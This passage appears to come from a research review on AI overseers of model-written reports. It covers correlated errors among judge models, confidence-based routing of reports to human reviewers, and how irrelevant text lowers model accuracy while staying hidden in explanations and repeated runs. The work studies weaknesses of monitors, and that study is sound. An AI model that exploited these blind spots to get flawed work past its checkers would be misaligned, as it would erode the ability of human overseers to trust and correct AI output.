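Agreement among many models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli calculates that a panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, where *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 count as about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong. The panel did no better than its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* counted as about 2.6 votes,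 though that panel did beat each of its members.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. An overseer could separately ask two models whether the interval for the coaching effect includes zero and whether it excludes zero. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. But if both wrongly answer that the interval excludes zero and does not include it, their answers are consistent and the method does not detect the mistake.

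### When to send a report to a person

People can't read every report, so an overseer has to decide which ones a person should read. In Kuhle's example with a checking cost of 0.2, skipping the check is worthwhile only if a report is more than 90% likely to be correct. That rule works only if the overseer's confidence is well calibrated, and the confidence of CRED's verifiers was not.

Jain and colleagues show how well the approach can work with a better measure of confidence. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. People judged the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, which made up 15% of the total but contained 47% of the model's errors. Across all the sentences, the model alone was correct on 87.7% and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 89.3%,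 or 91.3% when people also saw the model's evidence.

A model's estimate of a problem's difficulty can be a much poorer guide. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage cut the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as the others. Asking for an explanation made answers more accurate in general but did not reduce the loss from the irrelevant passage.

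In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on the problems they rated easiest, from 67% to 49%. On the problems they rated hardest, accuracy fell from 38% to 32%. Part of this difference arises because models that never solve a problem can't do worse on it. The models also rated problems with the added passage as slightly easier, though that result could be due to chance.

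If an overseer had sent people the problems that each model rated hardest, those problems would have made up 17% of the cases with the added passage but included only 22% of the wrong answers. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have included 17% of the wrong answers on average.

The comparison with the fact-checking model is not quite fair, because a difficulty rating made in advance differs from confidence in a finished answer. The models were also solving problems rather than checking someone else's work. But long reports contain many passages irrelevant to the main result, and the explanations gave little warning. The final answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often with the irrelevant passage (85%) as without it (86%).

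Repeating the question exposes unreliable answers better in some models than in others. With the added passage, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often between runs, which an overseer could notice. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so their consistency would have looked like confidence.

Passing doubtful cases to another automated judge is cheaper than asking a person, but it may add little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. People should therefore also check a random sample of the reports the overseer is sure about, to learn how often it is wrong.
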